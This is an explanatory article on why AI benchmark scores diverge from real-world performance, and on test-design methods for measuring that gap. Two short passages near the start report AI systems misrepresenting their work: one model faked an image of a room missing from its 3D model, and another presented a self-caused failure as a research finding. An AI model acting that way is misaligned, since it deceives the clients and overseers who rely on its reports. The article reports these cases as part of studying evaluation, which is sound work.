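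The testers also tried to replace the human judges with a language model. They adjusted it until it gave earlier models the right average score, about 3%, but it scored newer models far too high. It gave GPT-5.5 a score of 17.9%, compared with 6.3% from human judges, and Opus 4.8 a score of 18.8%, compared with 8.3%. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom that its 3D model did not contain. A judge would notice this only by opening the 3D file, which current models do badly. The automated judge was still useful for choosing between models, because it ranked them in nearly the right order, with a rank correlation of 0.90.

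Models did not succeed less often on the freelance projects that would take a person longer, so another common way of predicting success failed as well. They could finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours, but could not transcribe a piece of music that a skilled professional would transcribe quickly. On programming tasks, models do tend to do worse the longer a task takes a person, which is why METR describes models by the length of task they can complete.

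### A research group tests its own work

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, had its staff judge models on work the group does itself, whereas the judges of freelance projects were not the clients. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe the first full round, with six models and 11 tasks in areas such as graphic design, data tools and planning experiments. Each model got about the same information and tools as a new employee would, including a workspace and a Google account. It had one attempt per task and no help.

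Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, each meeting 65% of the requirements on Epoch's marking scheme. But *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) says that a manager would have rejected every piece of work or sent it back for revision. The models tended to meet the easier requirements and miss the ones that needed judgement. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models but set their token limit so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported this as an important finding about what those models could do. Human testers have made the same mistake, as the earlier cases of token limits show.

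*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) repeated the exercise in November with newer models. None met the standard for an employee on any task, though two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, although the two score about the same on Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score.

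A 17-point difference between models that tie on benchmarks suggests that the index doesn't measure something Epoch's work requires. But there were only 11 tasks. If the difference typically varied by 25 points from task to task, the standard error would be about 7.5 points, and the true gap could be anywhere from a few points to more than 30. Staff at one organisation both set and marked the tasks, and people elsewhere might value other things.

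Epoch's trial leaves out the help that workers normally give a model. An employee who receives a cluttered chart can ask for a simpler one, and the second draft might be good enough. The scores estimate how well a model could replace an employee, but they probably underestimate how useful it is to an employee who works with it.

### How the mix of tasks creates a gap

A benchmark can also mislead because its mix of tasks differs from the user's, as Gans argues. The size of this effect is:

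deployment loss − benchmark loss = sum over tasks of (use weight − benchmark weight) × task loss

The *loss* on a task is how often the system fails at it, and a task's *weight* is its share of the benchmark or of the work. The formula follows from these definitions because the overall losses on the benchmark and in the work are averages of the same failure rates with different weights.

Suppose an accounting firm is choosing between two systems.

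| Task | Share of benchmark | Share of firm's work | A fails | B fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing to clients | 50% | 20% | 5% | 15% |
| Copying figures from invoices | 40% | 30% | 20% | 25% |
| Deciding how to treat unusual payments | 10% | 50% | 60% | 20% |
| Failure rate on the benchmark | | | 16.5% | 19.5% |
| Failure rate in the firm | | | 37% | 20.5% |

For system A, the three tasks contribute −0.3 × 5 = −1.5, −0.1 × 20 = −2 and 0.4 × 60 = 24 percentage points to the gap. These add up to 20.5, the difference between 16.5 and 37. The gap comes from unusual payments, which the benchmark hardly covers. If the firm relied on the benchmark, it would choose A, although B fails only a little more than half as often as A on the firm's work.

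A difference between the mix of tasks in a benchmark and the mix in a firm's work matters only because AI systems are better at some tasks than others. If a system failed equally often at every task, its benchmark score would match its results at the firm, however unusual the firm's work.

*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) argues that users run into a system's weaknesses more often than an average suggests. Gans imagines a bridge with equal numbers of 2-metre and 8-metre spans, where the long spans sag dangerously. The average span is 5 metres, but someone crossing the bridge spends 80% of the walk on long spans, so the average span underfoot is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8, or 6.8 metres. Twice as many supports would halve the length of every span, but the walker would still spend 80% of the time on the longer ones.

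The spans stand for gaps in what the system knows. The argument works if the test counts each gap once, as the engineer counts each span once when averaging them. But benchmarks count questions, and a benchmark whose questions matched what users ask would already give the 6.8. People can also learn where the large gaps are and avoid them. If the accounting firm had its own staff handle unusual payments and gave A only letters and invoices, in the same proportions as before, A would fail 14% of the time, slightly less often than on the benchmark.

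Gans's formula also assumes that a system fails at a given task equally often in the test and in use. In the Oxford trial it did not, since the scenarios were the same on both sides and the results were 60 points apart. A fuller account needs a second term:

total gap = (effect of the task mix, as above) + sum over tasks of use weight × (loss in use − loss in the test)

The second term covers everything else that changes between test and use, including the person typing, the tools and the standard of acceptable work. The gap in METR's code review falls entirely under this term, because the maintainers judged the same changes that the automated tests had passed. Reweighting a benchmark to match a hospital's or a software company's tasks would not have closed either gap.

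Many published comparisons mix the effect of the test setting with the effect of using different tasks. Stanford University's AI Index, an annual survey of the field, reports that robots succeed at 89.4% of tasks in a simulated benchmark and at 12% of real household tasks. The usual explanation, that robots fail when they leave the simulation, surely accounts for part of the gap, since real objects slip, bend and turn up in unexpected places. But the household tasks also differ from the simulated ones and may be much harder. To find out how much the simulation itself misleads, someone would have to give the robot the same jobs in a real kitchen and in a simulated copy of it.

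### Where tests have underestimated AI

Researchers have mostly looked for overestimates of competence, which may be easier to find than underestimates. Users notice when a model that scored well fails at work, but few people try a model at a job that its scores suggest it cannot do.

Two software projects from 2026 went better than tests of short tasks would have suggested. In July, Jarred Sumner described moving Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, from one programming language to another. Bun had about 535,000 lines of code, and the move took 11 days with one engineer supervising Claude. GitHub rebuilt the software behind its Copilot agent in about three and a half months, producing more than 800,000 lines of code. One engineer did most of the work with support from a team. He spent about $120,000 on AI and estimated that the project would once have taken a whole team a year or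 two.

A benchmark like SWE-bench, which gives the model one try at a small repair, leaves out much of what made these projects possible. The agents could work for days, an expert could correct them, and the old program showed exactly what the new one had to do. Translating a working program may also be easier for a model than deciding what a new one should do. By the formula above, a company with many old programs to translate could find models far more useful than their benchmark scores imply.

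However, these are single successes, and the people who achieved them chose to publish them. If 200 companies tried such a rewrite and ten succeeded, readers might hear only about the ten. Anthropic's launch announcement for Fable 5.2 has the same limitation. It lists software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible, three working electronic devices and two solved problems in black hole physics, and a company announcing a product has no reason to list failed attempts. A real success shows that a model can do the job, but estimating how often it would succeed requires counting the failures too.

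Some of the more systematic evidence also suggests that tests underestimate AI systems. METR's second experiment probably understated how much time AI saves, because participants withheld the tasks on which they expected it to save the most time. Epoch dropped a simple chart-making task from its trial because Fable 5.1 could usually make an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. That was reasonable, but if testers keep removing tasks that models have mastered, the average score will understate how much of the original work models can do.

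### Whether the leading model on a benchmark leads at work

None of these AI studies reports a validity coefficient like the ones for work-sample tests. Calculating one would require dozens of models doing the same job under the same conditions, but most companies use one or two. Even a record of every model's success at work could rank the models incorrectly if users bring harder tasks to better systems, as in the earlier example.

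Existing rankings often disagree. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reports that when GPT-6 Astra came out, it was 2 points ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 on Epoch's index. But it was 3 points behind on the software benchmarks alone (164 against 167), and its overall lead owed much to a record 170 in mathematics. A software company that chose by the overall score would have picked the weaker model for its work. The two models tied in Epoch's October trial.

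The ranking of their successors depends on who sets the tasks. Fable 5.2 led GPT-6.2 Astra by 17 points on Epoch's tasks. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks in 11 fields, such as chip design, law and biology, but described it as bad at software engineering. They deliberately left out fields like government and real estate, where they expect AI to matter less. Both results could be right, since each group gave more weight to the work it cares about.

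Differences in benchmark scores may not matter to many users. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, finds Fable 5.2 no better than Claude Opus 5.5 for most everyday purposes and recommends it for long or difficult tasks. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 scored 41% and Opus 5.5 scored 21% on the Remote Labor Index, whose projects can take a professional many hours. Someone who mainly wants help with emails would seldom use the extra ability they were paying for.

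Averages of how far benchmarks overstate real performance circulate in the industry, but they deserve little trust unless they come with the studies behind them. An average depends on which tests, uses and models it includes, and the gap can vary widely even within a single trial. In the Oxford trial, with the same people, models and scenarios, the test overestimated success by at least 60 points for naming a condition and by at least 12 points for deciding where to seek care.

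## How to design tests that allow for their own conditions

The gap between test and use can vary from 12 to 60 points within one trial, so no fixed correction will turn a benchmark score into a forecast of performance in use. But testers can measure how much their own conditions affect a score and change the ones that distort it. Schools have long experience of this because they have to examine pupils who cannot see the page, hold a pen or read English well.

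### Extra time and the interaction hypothesis

An *accommodation* is a change to a test's standard conditions, such as extra time, large print or a separate room, for candidates those conditions would hold back. A blind pupil who gets a mathematics paper in Braille still has to do the mathematics. But an accommodation can give an unfair advantage. If every pupil would score higher with another half hour, those who get it gain marks the others could also have gained.

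Sireci, Li and Scarpati, in *The Effects of Test Accommodation on Test Performance*, reviewed the usual way of telling these cases apart, the *interaction hypothesis*. It holds that a proper accommodation raises the scores of candidates who need it and leaves other candidates' scores unchanged. If that happens, the barrier was probably irrelevant to the construct. The quantity to look at is:

differential gain = gain of affected candidates − gain of other candidates

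Suppose extra time raises dyslexic pupils' average score from 52 to 64 and other pupils' average from 70 to 73. The differential gain is 12 − 3, or 9 points.

Some experiments fit the hypothesis well. In Texas, researchers randomly assigned third-graders to take a state reading test in the usual way or in two sessions, with names and parts of the questions read aloud. Only children who had trouble decoding words benefited, and their odds of passing rose sevenfold. But when Sireci and colleagues reviewed about 40 studies, they found few consistent results. The main exception was extra time, which usually helped students with disabilities more than it helped others. The reviewers proposed revising the hypothesis, and many researchers now accept a weaker version in which affected candidates need only gain more than the rest. If extra time helps the rest too, the standard limit is probably too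 short for everyone, and a longer limit for all would be fairer than extra time for a few.

The check can mislead if unaffected candidates already score near 100%, since they have little room to improve. It also cannot show what belongs to the construct. A calculator in an arithmetic test would help pupils who cannot multiply and do nothing for those who can. This would be a perfect interaction, even though the test is supposed to measure multiplication. Guidance from NAGB, the board that oversees America's national school tests, allows extra time in a reading test only if the test is not meant to measure reading speed, and warns that reading the test aloud probably changes what it measures.

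### The same check on a language model

To run this check on models, a tester starts with a suspected barrier, such as a rule that every answer must be in JSON. The tester also needs separate evidence of which models the barrier affects, or "affected" will just mean "improved". Pupils have a diagnosis. For models, the tester can use one set of questions to count the answers that the grading software cannot read, and a fresh set for the comparison. Every model answers the fresh set twice, once in JSON and once in any form that a reader would understand. The results might look like this:

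| | JSON required | Any clear form | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models that often break the format | 41% | 68% | 27 |
| Models that rarely break it | 74% | 75% | 1 |

The differential gain is 26 points, so the JSON rule was hiding many correct answers in the first group. If both groups had gained 27 points, the new grader might have been accepting wrong answers, which the tester could check by giving it answers known to be wrong.

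Models are easier than pupils to test under different conditions, because they can retake the same questions without remembering them. *The Effects of Testing Accommodations on Students' Performances and Reactions to Testing* tested 170 pupils with and without accommodations, which required two equivalent versions of each test.

Sometimes a test condition affects every model, leaving no unaffected group for comparison. Testers can then compare tasks instead. For example, the standard ARC-AGI-3 setup discarded a model's reasoning after each move, which hampers any model that reasons. Keeping the reasoning should raise scores on a game with many moves but not on a puzzle that takes a single reply. If scores on the single-reply puzzles rise just as much, something other than memory caused the gain.

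The method needs many questions because a differential gain combines four scores, each with its own chance error. If each score comes from 500 separate questions and accuracy is around 70%, the standard error is about 2 percentage points for one score and about 4 for the differential gain. Using the same questions in both conditions reduces the differential gain's standard error. The method also finds only the barriers that testers think to look for.

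### Conditions as a sample

Some conditions have no correct setting, such as which of a hundred clear wordings to use for a question. *Generalizability theory*, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in a 1972 book, treats the chosen wording as a sample from all the wordings the tester would have accepted. It treats questions, graders and test setups the same way. Researchers vary these conditions in a pilot study, estimate how much each contributes to the variance in scores, and calculate where extra runs would reduce the error most. This method separates a prompt's effect on all models from its effect on a particular model, which the decomposition in *Brittlebench* does not do.

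That distinction matters when comparing two models, because only an effect on a particular model changes the gap between them. Suppose these model-by-prompt effects have a standard deviation of 4 points. Then:

standard error of the difference = √(2 × 4² / number of prompts)

Two models can each react to a prompt in their own way, so both add variance to the difference between their scores. The standard error of that difference is 5.7 points with one prompt and 1.6 with twelve. A 5-point lead is therefore weak evidence if it comes from one prompt and strong evidence if it comes from twelve.

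*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) analysed 17 models on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of tasks that models carry out by typing commands. Each model had run in one or more of six setups. The effect of the setup varied from model to model, with a standard deviation of 3.5 points. The leaderboard's published error margins, which reflect only reruns of the same 89 tasks, separated four of the 16 pairs of models ranked next to each other. Once Messing allowed for the choice of tasks and setup, the margins overlapped in every pair.

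Adding questions does little to reduce this kind of error. Suppose the choice of 500 questions adds a standard error of 2 points to the difference between two models' scores.

| Prompts | Questions | Standard error of the difference |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 6.0 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 5.8 |
| 12 | 500 | 2.6 |

The test in the last row doesn't have to take twelve times as many runs as the one in the first. The tester can divide the 500 questions among the twelve prompts and ask each model every question once, giving both models the same prompt for each question. But each prompt then gets only about 42 questions, too few to show which prompts cause trouble.

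The choice of judge can matter more than the wording of the prompt. On AILuminate, a benchmark that uses language models to judge whether responses are safe, Messing found that about 73% of the variance involved the choice of judge, and less than 0.5% came from prompt wording alone. Using three prompts and three judges instead of one of each cut the standard error by about half, at nine times the cost. The largest design he considered cost 120 times as much and removed only another 5%. A small pilot can therefore save a lot of money, though it cannot show whether the judges share a mistaken idea of what is safe.

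### Ranking models or ranking systems

Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, applied the theory to benchmarks on which models use tools to carry out tasks in several steps. They calculated reliability, the share of variance that reflects the differences the tester cares about. In simplified form:

reliability = M / (M + S / number of setups + T / number of tasks)

M is the variance between models that persists across setups and tasks. S is the variance that arises because some setups suit some models better than others, and T is the equivalent for tasks. As the number of tasks grows, the term containing T shrinks towards zero, but the term containing S stays the same.

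On nine benchmarks, the reliability of rankings was between 0.94 and 0.99 when each entry was a particular model in a particular setup, but between 0.15 and 0.84 when ranking the models themselves. Adding unlimited similar tasks would have raised these lower figures by at most 0.10. On Online-Mind2Web, a test of using websites, it would have raised reliability only from 0.148 to 0.153.

So a company that will buy a model together with its software can trust such a leaderboard's order more than a company that will build its own software around the model can. The exact figures are uncertain because each benchmark had only two or three setups. For Online-Mind2Web, the estimated agreement between rankings from different setups was 0.15, but plausible values ranged from almost zero to 0.58. The scores can also be unreliable even when the order is reliable.

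To support a claim about models' general ability at such work, Hardy and colleagues recommend spreading the same number of tasks over many benchmarks, which they project would raise reliability from 0.44 to 0.75. Running about 14 tasks from each of the nine benchmarks would cost some $8,000 and give a reliability of 0.71, whereas the full set cost more than $47,000.

### Which prompts belong in the sample

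The figure of 1.6 points assumes that the twelve prompts are independent draws from the prompts that matter. Twelve light rewordings of one template are not independent, because a model that handles the template poorly will do badly on all of them. If the prompts' effects on a model's score have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error is 4.2 points. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) warns against analysing its 36 pieces of question-framing text as independent samples, because they came from combining six versions of one part with six of another.

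The prompts must also resemble the ones people will use. If all twelve read like exam questions and the users are nurses typing on their phones, adding more exam-style prompts will make the result more precise but no more relevant to those nurses.

The choice of which test conditions to exclude can affect the result more than the statistical method does. On MMLU, Messing found that accuracy ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3% across four prompts, and that prompts accounted for 2.7% of the variance in the estimate. He had excluded a fifth prompt, which did not tell the models to answer with a letter, so many responses ran on until the software cut them off. If he had counted those responses as wrong, prompts would have accounted for 70% of the variance. Excluding that prompt is right for measuring what models know, but it would be a mistake for predicting how they will perform in software that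 omits the same instruction.

### Moving the options and negating the question

A tester can also score sensitivity to wording separately. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, introduced the AA-Symmetry test in November for models that choose from a fixed list of options and give each a probability. It has 120 base questions and 440 variations, which reorder the options, swap their labels or negate a yes-or-no question. For example, a model that answers yes to "Is this invoice overdue?" should answer no to "Is this invoice not overdue?"

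The current scoring rule, which Artificial Analysis publishes, gives a question zero if the model's preferred option changes between versions. Otherwise, the score depends on how far the probability of that option moves:

score = 1 − range of (p − 1/K) / (1 − 1/K)

Here p is the option's probability and K is the number of options. Suppose there are four options and a model gives its choice a probability of 0.70 in one version and 0.85 in another. Adjusting for guessing changes these to 0.6 and 0.8, so the score is 0.8.

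In the November AA-Symmetry results, Mammoth 27B kept the same answer on 99% of questions, and Clef did so on 67%. Artificial Analysis attributes Mammoth's result largely to its repeatedly saying, with high confidence, that it did not know. A model that always gave that response would be perfectly consistent but useless. AA-Symmetry makes up 15% of the company's overall index, and most of the rest depends on correct answers. Researchers also cannot use the test to correct scores on other benchmarks, because a model may cope with reordered options and still fail when a long document has an unusual layout.

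### Published setups and private questions

Publishing the whole setup lets outsiders find faults the tester missed. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* gives the prompt templates, the rules for extracting answers, the number of repeats, the grading method and whether the model had tools. Such openness is still unusual. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a call for comments from the US standards agency, describes consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge". Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, note that only 16% of the 445 benchmark articles in Bean and colleagues' review used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

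Running each task three times averages out luck between runs, but it doesn't reduce error from the prompt and setup, which all three runs share. In Messing's MMLU experiment, a tester who asked every question three times made errors 1.6 to 2.4 times as large as one who used the same number of runs on new questions and then new prompts.

Developers can also train a model to suit a published test. To limit this, testers can publish the method but keep the questions secret. Artificial Analysis (2026) said in October that 60% of its main index now came from tests with private questions or answers. Secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to spot faulty questions, so an independent reviewer still needs to check them. Testers also have to replace old questions, so a higher score may come from a change in the test. Raschka, who keeps a public gallery of these scores, records the date and version of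 each for this reason.

### A best-effort score and an ordinary score

A tester should report both a best-effort score and an ordinary score, because they measure different things. The best-effort score comes from elicitation, which means tuning the setup to get the model's best performance, and it estimates what a skilled and patient user could get. The ordinary score is an average over the prompts, settings and tools that a named group of users would have. A single figure between the two would mislead a safety team about the worst that could happen and a buyer about everyday performance. The gap also helps show how much ordinary use could improve. If a model scores 84% at its best and 71% in ordinary use, training the staff or improving the software could raise the ordinary score by up to 13 points.

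The tester should choose the best-effort prompt on one set of questions and score it on another, because luck helps decide which prompt wins. Du, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation*, ranked 20 prompts for three small models on repeated samples of questions. For one model on MMLU, a different prompt won on each of five samples of 200 questions. Most of the changes in rank were among prompts of similar quality, so choosing the wrong one would do little harm. Reporting the winner's score from the same questions is a bigger problem, because that score is inflated. If 20 prompts all had a true accuracy of 80%, and their scores on 200 questions had a correlation of 0.75, the best score would be about 2.6 points too high.

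The ordinary score is harder to define because students, programmers and hospital clerks use the same model differently. A tester has to say whose use the score represents, and may need to report several scores.

Even two averages don't show how consistently a model performs. If a model always fails the same tasks, a firm can give those tasks to its staff, but if the failures vary from run to run, the firm has to check everything. Princeton researchers, drawing on more than 500 benchmark runs with 14 models, urged NIST to make this kind of reliability a goal of testing alongside accuracy.

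### Realism and control

Standardising test conditions makes scores comparable but can make them less relevant to real work. If each company tests its own model with its own prompts and tools, nobody can tell whether a higher score comes from the model. If everyone uses the same bare prompt, the comparison is fair but may have little bearing on anyone's work. Sireci and colleagues call an accommodated standardised test an oxymoron for much the same reason.

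A test can be realistic in some respects and controlled in others. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* uses realistic work tasks from 44 occupations, gives every model the same software for running commands and browsing the web, and compares the results in pairs without revealing which model produced each one. The software may still suit one model better than another.

A better compromise, from generalizability theory, is to standardise a sample of conditions instead of a single condition. Every model gets the same twelve prompts and the same three setups, all chosen to resemble those in use. The scores remain comparable, and no single arbitrary choice decides them. This takes more work than using one standard setup, and it still leaves out anything the tester did not think to vary, including the person using the model.

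### Tests drawn from usage records

The most direct way to get realistic prompts is to take them from records of use. A company can draw conversations at random from its logs, remove personal details, keep the typos and missing context, and have a new model write the next reply. The mix of tasks will then match the company's own, so wrong task weights no longer contribute to the gap between test results and performance in use. A company without logs can approximate its mix by reweighting existing tests. Artificial Analysis does this for fields such as law and finance, weighting each ability by how often the field's real tasks require it.

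Real prompts seldom come with an answer key, so a person or a model has to judge the replies. Messing compared language-model judges with people's votes on 4,676 matches from Chatbot Arena, where the voters had written the prompts. A single judge with one judging prompt agreed with the human vote 67.0% of the time. Averaging three judges over five judging prompts raised this to 72.5%. The panel still disagreed with more than a quarter of the votes, though some disagreement is inevitable because people differ too.

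Recorded conversations also fix what the user says. If the new model asks a useful question, nobody answers it, and the user's later messages respond to what the old model wrote. The logs leave out tasks that users never tried because they expected the old model to fail. Such a test therefore works well for deciding whether to replace one customer-service model with a similar one, but poorly for finding out whether the new model could do a job nobody has given it before.

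### Field trials

A field trial puts real users back into the test. NIST's ARIA programme uses it as the last of three layers. GovCIO Media's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* describes model testing as checking whether a system works as advertised, red-teaming as looking for ways to misuse it, and field testing as observing people using it in realistic scenarios. The methods are still new, and the remaining work listed in NIST's report on the first pilot includes finding better ways to measure uncertainty and to check whether results hold in other contexts.

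Trials need many people. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in success from 50% to 60%, at the usual 5% threshold for significance, a researcher needs about 390 people in each group. Detecting a rise half as large takes about four times as many. Running a benchmark 1,600 times may take an afternoon, but recruiting that many nurses could take a year, and the company may have replaced the model by then. The medical chatbot trial described earlier took place in 2024, and its results came out in 2026.

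It makes sense to save trials with real people for decisions where a mistake would be serious, and to use each trial to check a cheaper test. Simulated users did not struggle with the same medical scenarios as real people, which is a good reason to distrust that simulation. If they had, researchers could have tried the next model on simulated users first. But agreement in one trial would not guarantee agreement for the next model, which may fail in new ways.

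A company that is about to switch models can run a trial at little extra cost by sending a random half of its customers' requests to the new model for a month and comparing how many problems each model solves. Random assignment gives both models requests of about equal difficulty, so the stronger model does not look worse just because it gets harder work. The trial will miss benefits that appear only after staff and customers have learned what the new model can do.
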